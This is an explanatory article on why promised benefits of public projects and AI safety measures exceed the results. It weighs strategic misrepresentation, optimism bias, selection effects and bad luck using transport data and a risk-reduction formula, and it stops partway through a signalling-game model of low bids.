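# Overstated safety benefits in AI proposals: incentives, evidence and checks from public project appraisal

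## What counts as overstating a safety benefit?

A safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI) is anything people propose to reduce harm from AI systems, such as a safeguard inside a product, a test before release, a research programme, a company policy or a law. Its safety benefit is how much it reduces expected harm, compared with what would have happened without it. People overstate that benefit when they promise a larger reduction than the measure delivers. They may do this knowingly or in good faith. Sometimes the overstatement comes from how decision makers choose among proposals, and no forecaster is at fault.

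Most of the vocabulary for judging such claims comes from the study of public works. Railways, tunnels and concert halls have promoters, the people or bodies that propose a project and gain if it goes ahead. Many of these projects have cost more and brought in less than their promoters forecast.

### Business cases and forecasts

A business case is a document that sets out a proposal's expected costs, benefits and risks for whoever decides on it. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising public spending, divides a business case into five parts, which cover why the government should act, which option gives the best value, how to buy what the project needs, whether public bodies can afford it, and how officials will run it.

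The department that wants the money writes the business case. The *Treasury Approvals Process guidance* (2026) from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, requires departments to use the Green Book for every spending proposal. Departments can approve smaller sums themselves. Proposals that exceed their limits, or are novel or contentious, generally need Treasury approval, according to *Assessing Business Cases*, also from HM Treasury. HM Treasury's *Publishing business cases* (2025) also requires departments to publish a business case, or a summary of one, within four months of Treasury approval for each project in the government's major projects portfolio. Outsiders can then compare the promise with the result years later, unless the project is exempt from publication for diplomatic reasons or because of highly sensitive commercial agreements.

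An ex ante estimate is made before the decision, and an ex post measurement is made after the project is in place. The benefit-cost ratio is expected benefits divided by expected costs, both expressed in money. The benefit shortfall is the amount by which measured benefits fall below the forecast.

Suppose planners forecast that a bridge will cost £100 million and yield benefits worth £200 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 2. The bridge costs what they expected, but traffic is lighter than expected and the benefits come to £120 million. The benefit shortfall is £80 million, and the actual ratio is 1.2. The bridge was still worth building. But if a rival project had an accurate ratio of 1.5, that project should have been funded instead, and the bridge's inflated forecast is the reason it wasn't.

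### Four reasons why a promise may exceed the result

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately overstating benefits or understating costs to win funding or approval. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Bent Flyvbjerg (2021) classifies it as lying.

Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to forecast better results than those that follow. Flyvbjerg's example is Geoffrey Faber, who founded the London publishing house Faber & Faber about a century ago. Faber presumably believed his forecast, because he invested his own money in the firm, along with his mother's and some friends'. A year later the firm was close to bankruptcy, and he wrote in his diary that he found his earlier confidence hard to justify.

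It is not always clear whether an overstatement is a mistake or a lie. Some forecasters suspect that their figures are too optimistic but decide not to look further, because optimistic figures win approval. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) calls this a "conspiracy of optimism" and counts people who decide to be optimistic as liars. That judgment fits people who agree among themselves to keep a number high, but it is harder to apply to an analyst who suspected a problem and was short of time.

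The selection effect is the overestimate that appears among chosen proposals because those overestimated by chance are more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that decision makers who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error, up or down, with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the chosen option will be overestimated by 0.85 on average.

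The remaining explanation is bad luck. A sound forecast allows for a range of outcomes, and some projects land at the poor end of it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) observes that managers typically blame bad luck when a project disappoints. Luck can excuse one project, but it is a poor excuse for a long run of them, because good luck should offset bad on average. Planners may not know which geological problem will hit their tunnel, but they can learn from earlier tunnels how often such problems occur.

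### What evidence would tell them apart

A private estimate that differs from the published one is the clearest sign of misrepresentation. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote Kim Utzon, the architect's son, who said that the publicised budget was an eighth of the real one and that politicians had chosen the low figure to get approval. By his account, the overrun against the real budget was about 100 per cent rather than 1,400. The family had a motive to say this because his father had taken the blame for the overrun, so budget papers from the time would be better evidence.

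Interviews can also show that forecasters knew more than they published. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2009) reports one British planner's remark that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to say so, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. If private and published figures match, honest optimism is the more likely explanation.

In the same article, Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes should scatter around zero, so a persistent lean towards high benefits and low costs must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, reply that selection produces the same lean even when the original forecasts are unbiased. They argue that the lean cannot prove deception, though they do not deny that promoters deceive. A consistent lean is therefore evidence against bad luck, but it does not rule out any of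 the other three explanations.

Errors that grow with competition are also ambiguous evidence of exaggeration. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare rail projects, whose promoters typically compete for discretionary grants, with roads, which usually draw on block grants. Passenger forecasts for rail are far too high on average, while traffic forecasts for roads are not, as one would expect if competition tempts promoters to exaggerate. But errors also grow with competition in Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, where every forecaster is honest. When fewer projects are selected, those that are selected tend to have larger errors in their favour.

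Comparing forecasts with outcomes for all candidates would help to separate these causes. If selection is the only cause, forecasts are right on average across all candidates but too low for the rejected ones. If promoters are deceptive or over-optimistic, forecasts across all candidates are too high on average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, stresses that a bias among chosen projects does not establish one among all candidates. The full comparison is impossible because nobody builds the rejected projects. Independent estimates for every candidate, made before the choice, are probably the nearest substitute.

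Flyvbjerg had favoured misrepresentation as the explanation and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had favoured optimism, but they came to agree that both operate and that misrepresentation is likely to matter more as stakes and political pressure rise. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) contains much the same view. High cost and political pressure are therefore reasons to examine a proposal more closely, but they cannot show what a particular promoter intended. Eliasson accepts that there is a good deal of anecdotal evidence of deliberate exaggeration, but notes that intent is difficult to prove.

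### Who makes AI safety proposals

AI developers ask investors for capital, officials for permission or lighter rules, and the public for trust. Their safety promises appear in documents such as frontier safety frameworks, and seldom in anything like a Treasury business case. These frameworks are published policies on the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. A developer may also offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

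Governments make proposals as well as deciding on them. A ministry that wants an AI safety programme has to persuade its treasury and then its legislature. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which existed until 2026, asked Parliament to approve a handful of spending totals, such as day-to-day costs and capital. Totals that broad cover far more than any one safety measure, so most scrutiny of a single measure has to happen earlier, in the business case. For a new law, the equivalent document is a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out the options considered and their main costs and benefits.

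Researchers and advocates ask donors for grants and lawmakers for rules. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives such grants. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a round of them in 2025, it said that assessors would judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to work that would not happen without the money. Applicants therefore have reason to stress both the potential impact of their work and its need for the grant.

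One organisation can hold several of these roles. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced that more than £27 million was available for the institute's Alignment Project, which supports some 60 research projects on making AI act as its makers intend. OpenAI, a developer, gave £5.6 million of it. The institute judges researchers' claims and also has to make claims for the programme itself. Elizabeth Greenberg, a trade journalist, quoted the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as hoping to "increase the chance" that advanced AI serves people safely. That statement is modest, but it doesn't specify how large an increase, so nobody could say later whether the project had fallen short.

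### The safety-benefit formula

To say how much a measure is supposed to achieve, a proposer needs four quantities:

**Safety benefit = baseline risk × share of that risk removed × probability that the measure is delivered as promised × size of the harm**

Baseline risk, *p*, is the probability of harm if the measure is not adopted. The formula compares expected harm with and without the measure, where *s* is the share of the risk removed, *d* is the probability of delivery and *H* is the size of the harm. Without the measure, expected harm is *pH*. With it, the risk falls to *p*(1 − *s*) with probability *d* and stays at *p* with probability 1 − *d*, so expected harm is *pH*(1 − *sd*). The difference is *psdH*. This assumes that a measure that fails in delivery removes no risk, and that the measure makes harm less likely, not less severe. If the measure also creates new risks, *s* must be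 the net share removed, which can be negative.

A proposer can exaggerate the benefit through each factor. A high baseline risk makes any measure look valuable. The UK government warns officials that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look unduly attractive, and that underestimating them has the opposite effect. Opponents of a measure can exploit the second error. Business as usual includes what others would do without the measure. If other developers would fix a flaw anyway, or an existing regulator would act, part of the claimed reduction is deadweight, the official term for outcomes that would have happened without the intervention. A proposer can also leave the period unclear, so that readers mistake a risk over ten years for a risk over one.

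The share of risk removed is easy to inflate by treating a test result as a reduction in harm. A filter that stops half the dangerous requests in a test will remove less than half the risk if the people most determined to do damage are also the ones who rephrase and try again. Sponsors can also overstate a proposal's benefit by claiming all of a reduction that depends partly on other measures. In the Green Book's example of a railway extension, the appraisal of the signalling system should not include the benefits of the whole railway. Similarly, the appraisal of a testing programme should not include the full reduction in risk if the programme works only when a separate law lets officials act on the results. If the sponsors of the programme and the sponsors of the law each claim the full reduction, they count it twice.

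Delivery is the easiest factor for proposers to leave out, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at 100 per cent. Flyvbjerg calls this kind of planning the "EGAP-principle", for Everything Goes According to Plan. But companies drop policies, agencies fail to enforce laws, and research often finds nothing useful.

Proposers are usually tempted to quote the worst case when they estimate the size of the harm. The probability and the harm must also belong to the same event. Multiplying the probability of any serious incident by the damage from a catastrophe gives a very large number that is not the expected harm from either.

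Moderate exaggerations multiply together to produce a large one. This table uses invented figures to compare a proposer's claim with a more cautious estimate of the same measure. Both assume the same size of harm.

| Factor | Proposer's claim | Cautious estimate | Claim ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Share of risk removed | one half | one quarter | 2 |
| Probability of delivery | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
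| Reduction in risk | 1 percentage point | 0.15 percentage points | 6.7 |

The claimed benefit is nearly seven times the cautious one, though no single factor is more than double its cautious value. If the proposer had also doubled the size of the harm, the gap would be more than thirteenfold. Counting passengers can eventually settle a dispute about a railway forecast, but no similar count can show whether a risk was 2 per cent or 1 per cent, so people could keep citing both estimates for years.

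Checking the assumptions one at a time might not expose the problem. The UK government asks officials to calculate switching values, meaning the level a key assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Suppose the invented measure justifies its cost if it removes at least 0.4 percentage points of risk. If only one of the proposer's figures changes, the measure would still just justify its cost with a baseline of 0.8 per cent, a fifth of the risk removed, or a 40 per cent chance of delivery. Each cautious figure in the table is comfortably above its threshold. But when all three cautious figures are used together, the measure removes 0.15 points, less than half of the 0.4 required.

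## How much do public projects overstate their benefits, and why?

Transport has the best records for comparing promised benefits with real ones, because passengers and vehicles are easy to count. Flyvbjerg collected forecast and actual traffic for 208 road and rail projects in 14 countries. On average, rail lines carried 51.4 per cent fewer passengers than forecast, so the forecasts were about twice the actual traffic. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. Roads carried 9.5 per cent more vehicles than forecast on average. Road forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent.

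Both road and rail projects cost more than forecast. In a sample of 258 projects, the average overrun was 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads.

### A larger sample

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) extended the comparison to 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. The projects were bridges, buildings, dams, power plants, rail, roads, tunnels and bus rapid transit (buses that run mostly in their own lanes). No statistical agency collects such figures, so the researchers and their associates spent more than twenty years gathering them from accounts, auditors' records, questionnaires, interviews and other people's studies. They included every project whose figures they judged reliable, and rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because it was unclear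 which year's prices a figure used.

For each project, Flyvbjerg and Bester used the forecast that decision makers had when they approved it. Later forecasts tend to be more accurate, but they come too late to affect the decision. They measured benefits in the first year of operation, in whatever unit the planners had used, such as passengers. They defend using the first year, even though traffic may take years to build up, on the grounds that projects that start below forecast tend to stay below it. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, passenger numbers were 45 per cent of the forecast for the opening year, and they had still not caught up with that forecast after twenty years.

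Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* reproduces the averages and sample sizes for the transport projects. The last column of this table is calculated from those averages.

| Type | Projects with cost data | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Projects with benefit data | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | Implied overstatement of benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
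| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 | 236% |
| Rail | 265 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 | 29% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester find that forecasters typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by about 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project. But the averages for roads, by far the largest group, imply an overstatement of less than 30 per cent. The 58 per cent benefit shortfall for bus rapid transit comes from four projects, too few to say much about buses in general. Only 327 of the 2,062 investments have data on both costs and benefits, so each type's average cost and benefit figures come largely from different projects. The researchers repeated their statistical tests on those 327 and reached similar results.

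Some projects did better than forecast overall. The Great Belt road bridge in Denmark cost 45 per cent more than planned but brought in 90 per cent more benefits, and a light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 per cent more and brought in 158 per cent more benefits. But in 80 per cent of investments, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

Across all eight project types, benefits averaged only 6 per cent below forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that one could call this surprisingly good for an economic prediction. Average cost overruns ranged from 24 per cent for roads to 85 per cent for dams, so most of the bias in public investment as a whole is in costs. This matters for AI because promoters of safety measures mostly make claims about benefits, where the bias in public works has been much smaller.

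Some types of transport project differ greatly from the 0.94 average, which is weighted towards roads because they account for 532 of the 659 projects with benefit data. If each of the five types counted equally, the average would be 0.76. For rail, the passenger forecasts distort the benefit-cost ratio slightly more than the cost forecasts do.

As the sample grew, the average rail shortfall fell from 51.4 per cent in the 2009 article to 34 per cent, and roads went from 9.5 per cent above forecast to 4 per cent below. Rail forecasts were much too high in both samples, but neither figure is reliable enough to apply to the next railway.

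### From traffic to value for money

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis done before a decision is "worse than worthless", because it leads governments to approve projects that they should never have started. That goes further than their data allow. They measured construction costs and first-year use, whereas a full benefit-cost ratio compares everything that society gives up for a project with everything it gains over the project's life. The two give the same percentage error only under seven conditions:

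1. The project costs nothing to run or maintain.
2. It has no effects outside markets, such as noise or cleaner air.
3. Market prices reflect what labour, land and materials really cost society.
4. Users' benefits are proportional to the amount of use.
5. Forecasts of users' benefits are wrong by the same percentage as forecasts of use.
6. Use stays at its first-year level, or grows just fast enough to keep the present value of each year's benefits the same.
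7. There are no wider benefits, such as new businesses around a station.

Real projects break several of these conditions. If a new road attracts fewer drivers than forecast, for example, each driver may save more time because the road is emptier, so the benefits fall by less than the traffic. Some departures would make the true error larger and others smaller. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that wider benefits should be roughly proportional to traffic. They also accept that their results are as much about predicting a project's impact as about cost-benefit analysis.

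Even if all seven conditions held, we could not work out from the errors how many projects cost more than they were worth, because the published results do not include the projects' benefit-cost ratios. On the averages in the table, a rail line delivers about 47 per cent of its forecast ratio. A line with a forecast ratio of 3 would therefore end up at 1.4, above the break-even point of 1, while a line with a forecast ratio of 2 would end up just below it, at 0.94.

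Reviews that directly compare forecast and actual returns are rare because most countries do not require them. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) cites a French government review in which 10 of 13 transport projects returned less than expected and five had negative returns. It also cites a small study of Norwegian roads in which appraisal worked fairly well.

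### The case for deception

Flyvbjerg has three main arguments for strategic misrepresentation as an explanation of forecasting errors. One is that forecasts tend to overstate benefits and understate costs. Of his five sets of errors, which covered costs and traffic for different kinds of project, only the set for road traffic fitted the pattern he expected from honest mistakes.

Flyvbjerg also argues that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. Traffic forecasts did not become more accurate over the 30 years he studied, and cost forecasts did not improve over 70, despite decades of spending on better data and methods. Flyvbjerg and Bester likewise found no improvement in their longer record. Flyvbjerg finds it hard to believe that a whole profession stayed optimistic for decades without noticing, though optimism might explain the errors of a planner who had forecast only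 one or two projects. Forecasters did not name optimism as a main cause when researchers asked them why forecasts go wrong, but he concedes that people may be unaware of their own optimism.

The argument from learning assumes that forecasters get useful feedback. A large railway can take many years to plan and build, and the forecaster may have changed jobs by the time it opens. If nobody compares the forecast with the result, an honest forecaster could repeat the same mistake for a whole career.

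The interviews are better evidence of intent. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi (2004) interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. One said promoters needed to show all the benefits because they knew they were competing with other projects for scarce money. Another said it was "all about passing the test" of project approval. A project manager thought most decent consultants would reject an obviously bad project, but that in doubtful cases they had a financial incentive to keep the project going. The consultants agreed that appraisals often focused more on benefits than costs, and said their clients had asked for this.

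Martin Wachs (1990), an American planning scholar, heard a more direct admission from a planner. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes his account of how the planner reluctantly and repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts to satisfy a local politician who wanted to win a federal grant. When the finished project had fewer passengers and higher costs than forecast, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's figures and that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake.

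Planners who refused to change their forecasts could lose their jobs. TR News, a transport research magazine, quoted Wachs as saying that he knew of at least five people who had been fired and could no longer find work in urban planning. They had objected to instructions to "revise" forecasts or had told newspapers about distorted ones.

Later interviews about New Starts, a federal programme that helps pay for new public transport lines in the United States, support part of this account. According to the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*, Carole Voulgaris found that forecasters between 1990 and 2003 had a motive to overestimate passenger numbers because projects competed for limited funds.

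The planner who changed his figures to win a grant was clearly engaged in strategic misrepresentation. Most of the British remarks are weaker evidence because they describe pressure and selective emphasis, and a promoter can emphasise a project's benefits without giving false figures. Flyvbjerg nevertheless says the two sets of interviews disprove the idea that honest error or optimism causes the bias where political pressure is high. The interviews do show that some planners deceived or felt pressure to deceive, but planners on other projects may have believed their own numbers.

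The interviews also don't show how common deception was. Wachs wrote of "nearly universal abuse", but the planners who agreed to talk to him may not have been typical. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues concluded that politics mattered more for rail forecasts than for road forecasts, according to the abstract reproduced in Planetizen's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (2005). That is plausible given how much worse the rail forecasts were, but larger errors alone don't show that the forecasters had political motives.

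### How honest forecasts can lean the same way

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how the selection effect could produce this pattern. Each proposal has a true payoff *X*, which becomes known only if someone builds the project. Decision makers see a forecast *Y*, which depends on *X* and a random error *ε*. Across all proposals, the forecasts are right on average, so E(*Y* − *X*) = 0.

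A proposal goes ahead if *Z* = *g*(*Y* − *c*, *δ*) is greater than zero. Here *c* is the bar that proposals have to clear, and *δ* stands for everything else that affects the decision, such as local politics. The function *g* rises with *Y* − *c*. A higher forecast therefore improves a proposal's chances but does not guarantee approval. The paper derives four propositions:

1. Among the chosen projects, forecasts are too high on average: E(*Y* − *X* | *Z* > 0) > 0.
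2. A higher bar makes this overestimate larger.
3. If the forecast is simply the true payoff plus an error, *Y* = *X* + *ε*, the overestimate is smaller for chosen projects with higher true payoffs.
4. If better projects tend to get higher forecasts, the chosen projects are better on average than the whole pool, and a higher bar increases the advantage.

The first proposition should hold because a proposal with a given true payoff is selected only if its error is large enough to lift the forecast over the threshold. Errors above a minimum are higher on average than errors in general, so selected proposals have more favorable errors, on average, than rejected ones. The third proposition follows because a weak proposal needs a larger error to be selected than a strong one.

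Suppose a government has ten proposals, each truly worth 100. The forecasts are unbiased, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 131 on average. The government funds that proposal and gets 100, which is 24 per cent less than forecast, although no one has lied or been too optimistic. The highest forecast would average about 111 with two proposals and about 150 with a hundred.

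Choosing the highest forecast is still sensible when proposals differ in quality. Suppose the true values also vary around 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The winning proposal now has a forecast of about 144 and delivers about 122. The government gets 15 per cent less than it expected, but a proposal picked at random would have delivered only 100 on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau use this point against Flyvbjerg's claim that such large errors make cost-benefit analysis strongly misleading.

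The first two propositions are slightly less general than the paper presents them. In the last example, suppose forecasters know how unreliable their estimates are and move each one halfway towards the average of 100. Their forecasts are still right on average across all proposals, and the same proposal still wins. But the winner's forecast is now about 122, which is what it delivers, so there is no disappointment. The first proposition therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as that forecasts are right on average at every level of true payoff. The proposition does apply to forecasters who report their raw estimates.

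The second proposition can fail because a higher bar also changes which proposals pass. If a few proposals are far better than the rest, only those few will pass a very high bar, and luck will hardly affect which ones do.

In practice, forecasters seem to have reported raw estimates. Flyvbjerg had come across no genuine reference class forecast of a project's costs and benefits before 2004, when he helped produce one for a tram line in Edinburgh. The basic selection effect is therefore probably present in his data.

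To see how large the effect might be, Eliasson and Fosgerau ran simulations based on 461 road and rail projects that were candidates for Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios.

When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the selected projects cost about 15 per cent more than forecast, and the forecasts overestimated their benefits by about 15 per cent. A standard deviation of 50 per cent roughly doubled both figures.

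The errors were larger when competition was stronger. The researchers copied the list ten times to make a pool of 4,610 proposals and set the standard deviation at 40 per cent. When they selected a tenth of the pool, costs were almost 40 per cent above forecast and the forecasts overestimated benefits by almost 30 per cent. Both errors grew rapidly as they selected a smaller share. The errors were smaller when the proposals differed more in their true costs and benefits, because the best ones were then easier to identify despite the noise.

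A review of 21 studies of real projects found average cost overruns of 0 to 50 per cent. The simulated overruns are of a similar size, so selection could account for much of what those studies found. The errors in rail passenger forecasts are harder to explain this way. Overestimating benefits by 30 per cent produces a shortfall of 23 per cent, but rail had average shortfalls of 34 per cent in one sample and 51.4 per cent in the other. Very noisy forecasts or very strong competition might produce shortfalls that large, but this explanation would need evidence that rail projects faced those conditions.

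Selection can also explain why forecasts did not improve. If forecasts stay as noisy and competition stays as strong, the selected projects will keep falling short of their forecasts by about the same amount, however honest and experienced the forecasters are. Flyvbjerg's finding that accuracy did not improve suggests that the forecasts did stay noisy.

The selection effect depends on forecasts influencing decisions, and some studies of Swedish and Norwegian roads have found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that predicted costs almost always matter because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas based on rough estimates before anyone publishes a forecast. This reply is more convincing for costs than for passenger numbers. But the deception explanation has the same weakness, because promoters have less reason to inflate passenger forecasts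 if decision makers ignore them.

Researchers could test the third proposition by checking whether the best-performing projects have the smallest overestimates. The paper does not run this test on real outcomes. A positive result would not rule out deception, because selection would still produce the same pattern if every promoter added the same amount to an otherwise honest forecast.

Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs, and they write of Flyvbjerg that "we cannot refute his conclusion".

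### The dispute over the cost data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticise both the data and the conclusions of a 2002 study of transport costs by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, which supplied much of the data and method for Flyvbjerg's later work. They describe its conclusions as "akin to being fake news" and call its choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes their complaints that the sample is unrepresentative, that the starting point for measuring overruns is ambiguous, and that no evidence supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attribute overruns largely to complexity and to changes in what a project includes.

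Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the stronger argument about the quality of the data. They agree that the sample is unrepresentative, and point out that the 2002 study said so. They think it probably makes overruns look smaller than they are, because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. They also cite Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects, 95 per cent of which went over budget. Most of the larger studies the critics preferred covered American highway schemes costing only a few million dollars each, and two of them had deliberately looked for projects with overruns.

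Researchers disagree about which budget to compare with the final cost, partly because they want to answer different questions. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would use the budget at the time the contract is signed, which is a fair way to judge a contractor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the time the government decides to build, because they want to know whether the government was well informed.

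Measured cost overruns can depend heavily on which estimate is used as the starting point. Eliasson followed Swedish projects from early planning to completion and found that estimated costs rose by 28 per cent on average when projects moved from early to late planning between one national plan and the next. After the final go-ahead, costs rose by only 7 per cent. But the government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the national plan, even if its estimated cost rose sharply. Projects were therefore in effect chosen years before the official decision to build, using much less accurate estimates.

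Most Swedish projects had small cost increases or none during planning, but a minority had very large ones. This does not look like routine trimming of every estimate by a similar amount. Eliasson thinks the underlying problem is that governments commit to projects before anyone has properly studied their costs and benefits. He adds that early commitment gives those who stand to gain a reason to understate costs and overstate benefits, so his explanation also allows for deception.

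Flyvbjerg and colleagues can cite the interviews as evidence that deception contributes to cost underestimates. It is harder for them to show that deception is a main cause, because the interviews don't indicate how much it contributes. They also repeat the argument based on the fact that the errors mostly fall in one direction, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had answered five years earlier. They reject the charge of a false dichotomy and describe delusion and deception as "complementary rather than alternative explanations".

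The critics continued their argument in 2019, when Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui claimed in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own plans, came from flawed methods. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (2019) also challenged that explanation, using records from a single public authority in Hong Kong so that the figures would be comparable. This dispute is almost entirely about costs, and it gives little reason to doubt that rail forecasts overestimated passenger numbers.

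### Which causes the evidence supports

Development banks are a useful comparison because they lend money for projects that governments propose. Parra López studied transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, with completion reports dated from 2000 to 2024. He compared each project's forecast rate of return to society with the rate calculated about a year after completion. On most measures he found no bias, and relatively few projects had negative returns.

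Parra López credits the way the banks work. The borrowing country promotes the project, and the bank appraises it and has to check the result afterwards. He infers that overstatement elsewhere has more to do with strategic misrepresentation than with a cognitive bias, since rules like these would probably restrain people who exaggerate on purpose.

That inference is reasonable but uncertain. Separating the two roles could also reduce honest optimism, because a bank's staff are probably less attached to a project than the people who thought of it. The banks' projects may also differ from the railways and tunnels that went badly wrong elsewhere. And the later figures come from the banks' own reports, written before most of the traffic that will determine the return has occurred.

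The banks' results also suggest that selection does not always cause a large bias. Banks presumably favour proposals with high forecast returns, so selection should bias their figures to some extent too. If the true bias is as small as Parra López found, either the banks' forecasts are fairly precise or the forecasts have only a modest influence on which proposals the banks fund.

Bad luck almost certainly does not explain the rail record, because chance would not make nine out of ten forecasts too high. It is also safe to say that some planners misrepresented their figures on purpose, since at least one described doing it. Selection probably contributed wherever governments chose between projects using uncorrected forecasts. The role of optimism is harder to establish, because most experiments demonstrating it involve simple tasks outside professional life.

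No one has measured how much each cause contributes. Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations suggest that selection could produce much of the typical cost overrun, but the rail passenger shortfalls are large enough that optimism or deception probably added to them.

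## Do AI developers, governments and advocates face the same incentives?

How much a promoter gains from exaggerating depends on the circumstances. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report on why traffic forecasts went wrong on 234 rail and road projects. Respondents gave deliberate slanting as a main cause for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The record of public works is therefore a guide to AI only where the people proposing safety measures are in a similar position to rail promoters.

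### Five conditions that make overstatement pay

Flyvbjerg and colleagues list several things that make deception more likely. The promoter and the decider want different things, know different things and care about different periods of time, and nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Research on lock-in, the tendency to stay committed to a poor project, adds that promoters benefit if a project is difficult to cancel. Together these give five conditions:

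1. Rivals compete for scarce money or approval.
2. The promoter knows more than the decider.
3. Results come late or never.
4. Promoters pay no penalty if their forecasts prove wrong.
5. A project is hard to stop once it has begun.

When proposals compete for funding, the one that looks best on paper wins. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the un-fittest", because the projects with the most inflated figures are funded and then fall furthest short of their forecasts.

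Delay lets promoters benefit from a forecast before anyone can check it. Politicians commonly serve four-year terms, while a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening. Investors can be misled in the same way. Shares in Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, more than tripled in the year and a half after it went public in 1987, so anyone who sold early profited from forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The shares fell by two thirds when cost overruns emerged, and by two thirds again when the revenue forecasts also proved too high.

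Some promoters deliberately make a project hard to stop. Joe Cahill, the premier who started the Sydney Opera House, reportedly told his staff to make so much progress that no successor could cancel it. Commitment can also build up without anyone planning it. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) describes the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight railway from the port of Rotterdam. The Dutch government put the line in its 1990 transport plan before anyone had properly studied alternatives such as inland shipping. An agreement with Germany about connecting the tracks strengthened the commitment, and a later review did not change the decision to build.

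Flyvbjerg and colleagues also mention differences in willingness to take risks, but these can bias a forecast in either direction. A promoter who wants a cautious government to fund a bridge will understate the risks, while someone who sells protection against a risk has reason to exaggerate it.

None of the five conditions requires dishonesty, and late results can keep sincere mistakes going too.

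### When honest and dishonest promoters look alike

*Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) uses a game theory model to explain why governments accept bids that turn out to be too low. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then decides what to do.

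A contractor bids to build a road. With probability *γ* the contractor is "able", meaning it can build the road for a low price *L*. Otherwise it is "unable". Only the contractor knows which it is. It bids either *L* or a higher price *H*, and the government accepts or rejects the bid.

A contractor that wins gets *R*, which stands for the reputation that comes with the work, and one that loses gets nothing. The government's payoff depends on the value of the road, *I*, and on the cost overrun, *C*:

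| Bid and contractor | Government's payoff if it accepts |
|---|---|
| Low bid, able contractor | *I* − *L* |
| Low bid, unable contractor | *I* − *L* − *C* |
| High bid, either contractor | *I* − *H* |

If the government rejects a bid, it gets zero.

Suppose the government accepts low bids and rejects high ones. An unable contractor gets *R* by bidding low and nothing by bidding high, so it bids low, just as an able contractor does. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. The government can't tell from the bid whether the contractor is able, so the government's expected payoff from accepting is *I* − *L* − (1 − *γ*)*C*. Accepting is worthwhile if *γ* is greater than 1 − (*I* − *L*)/*C*.

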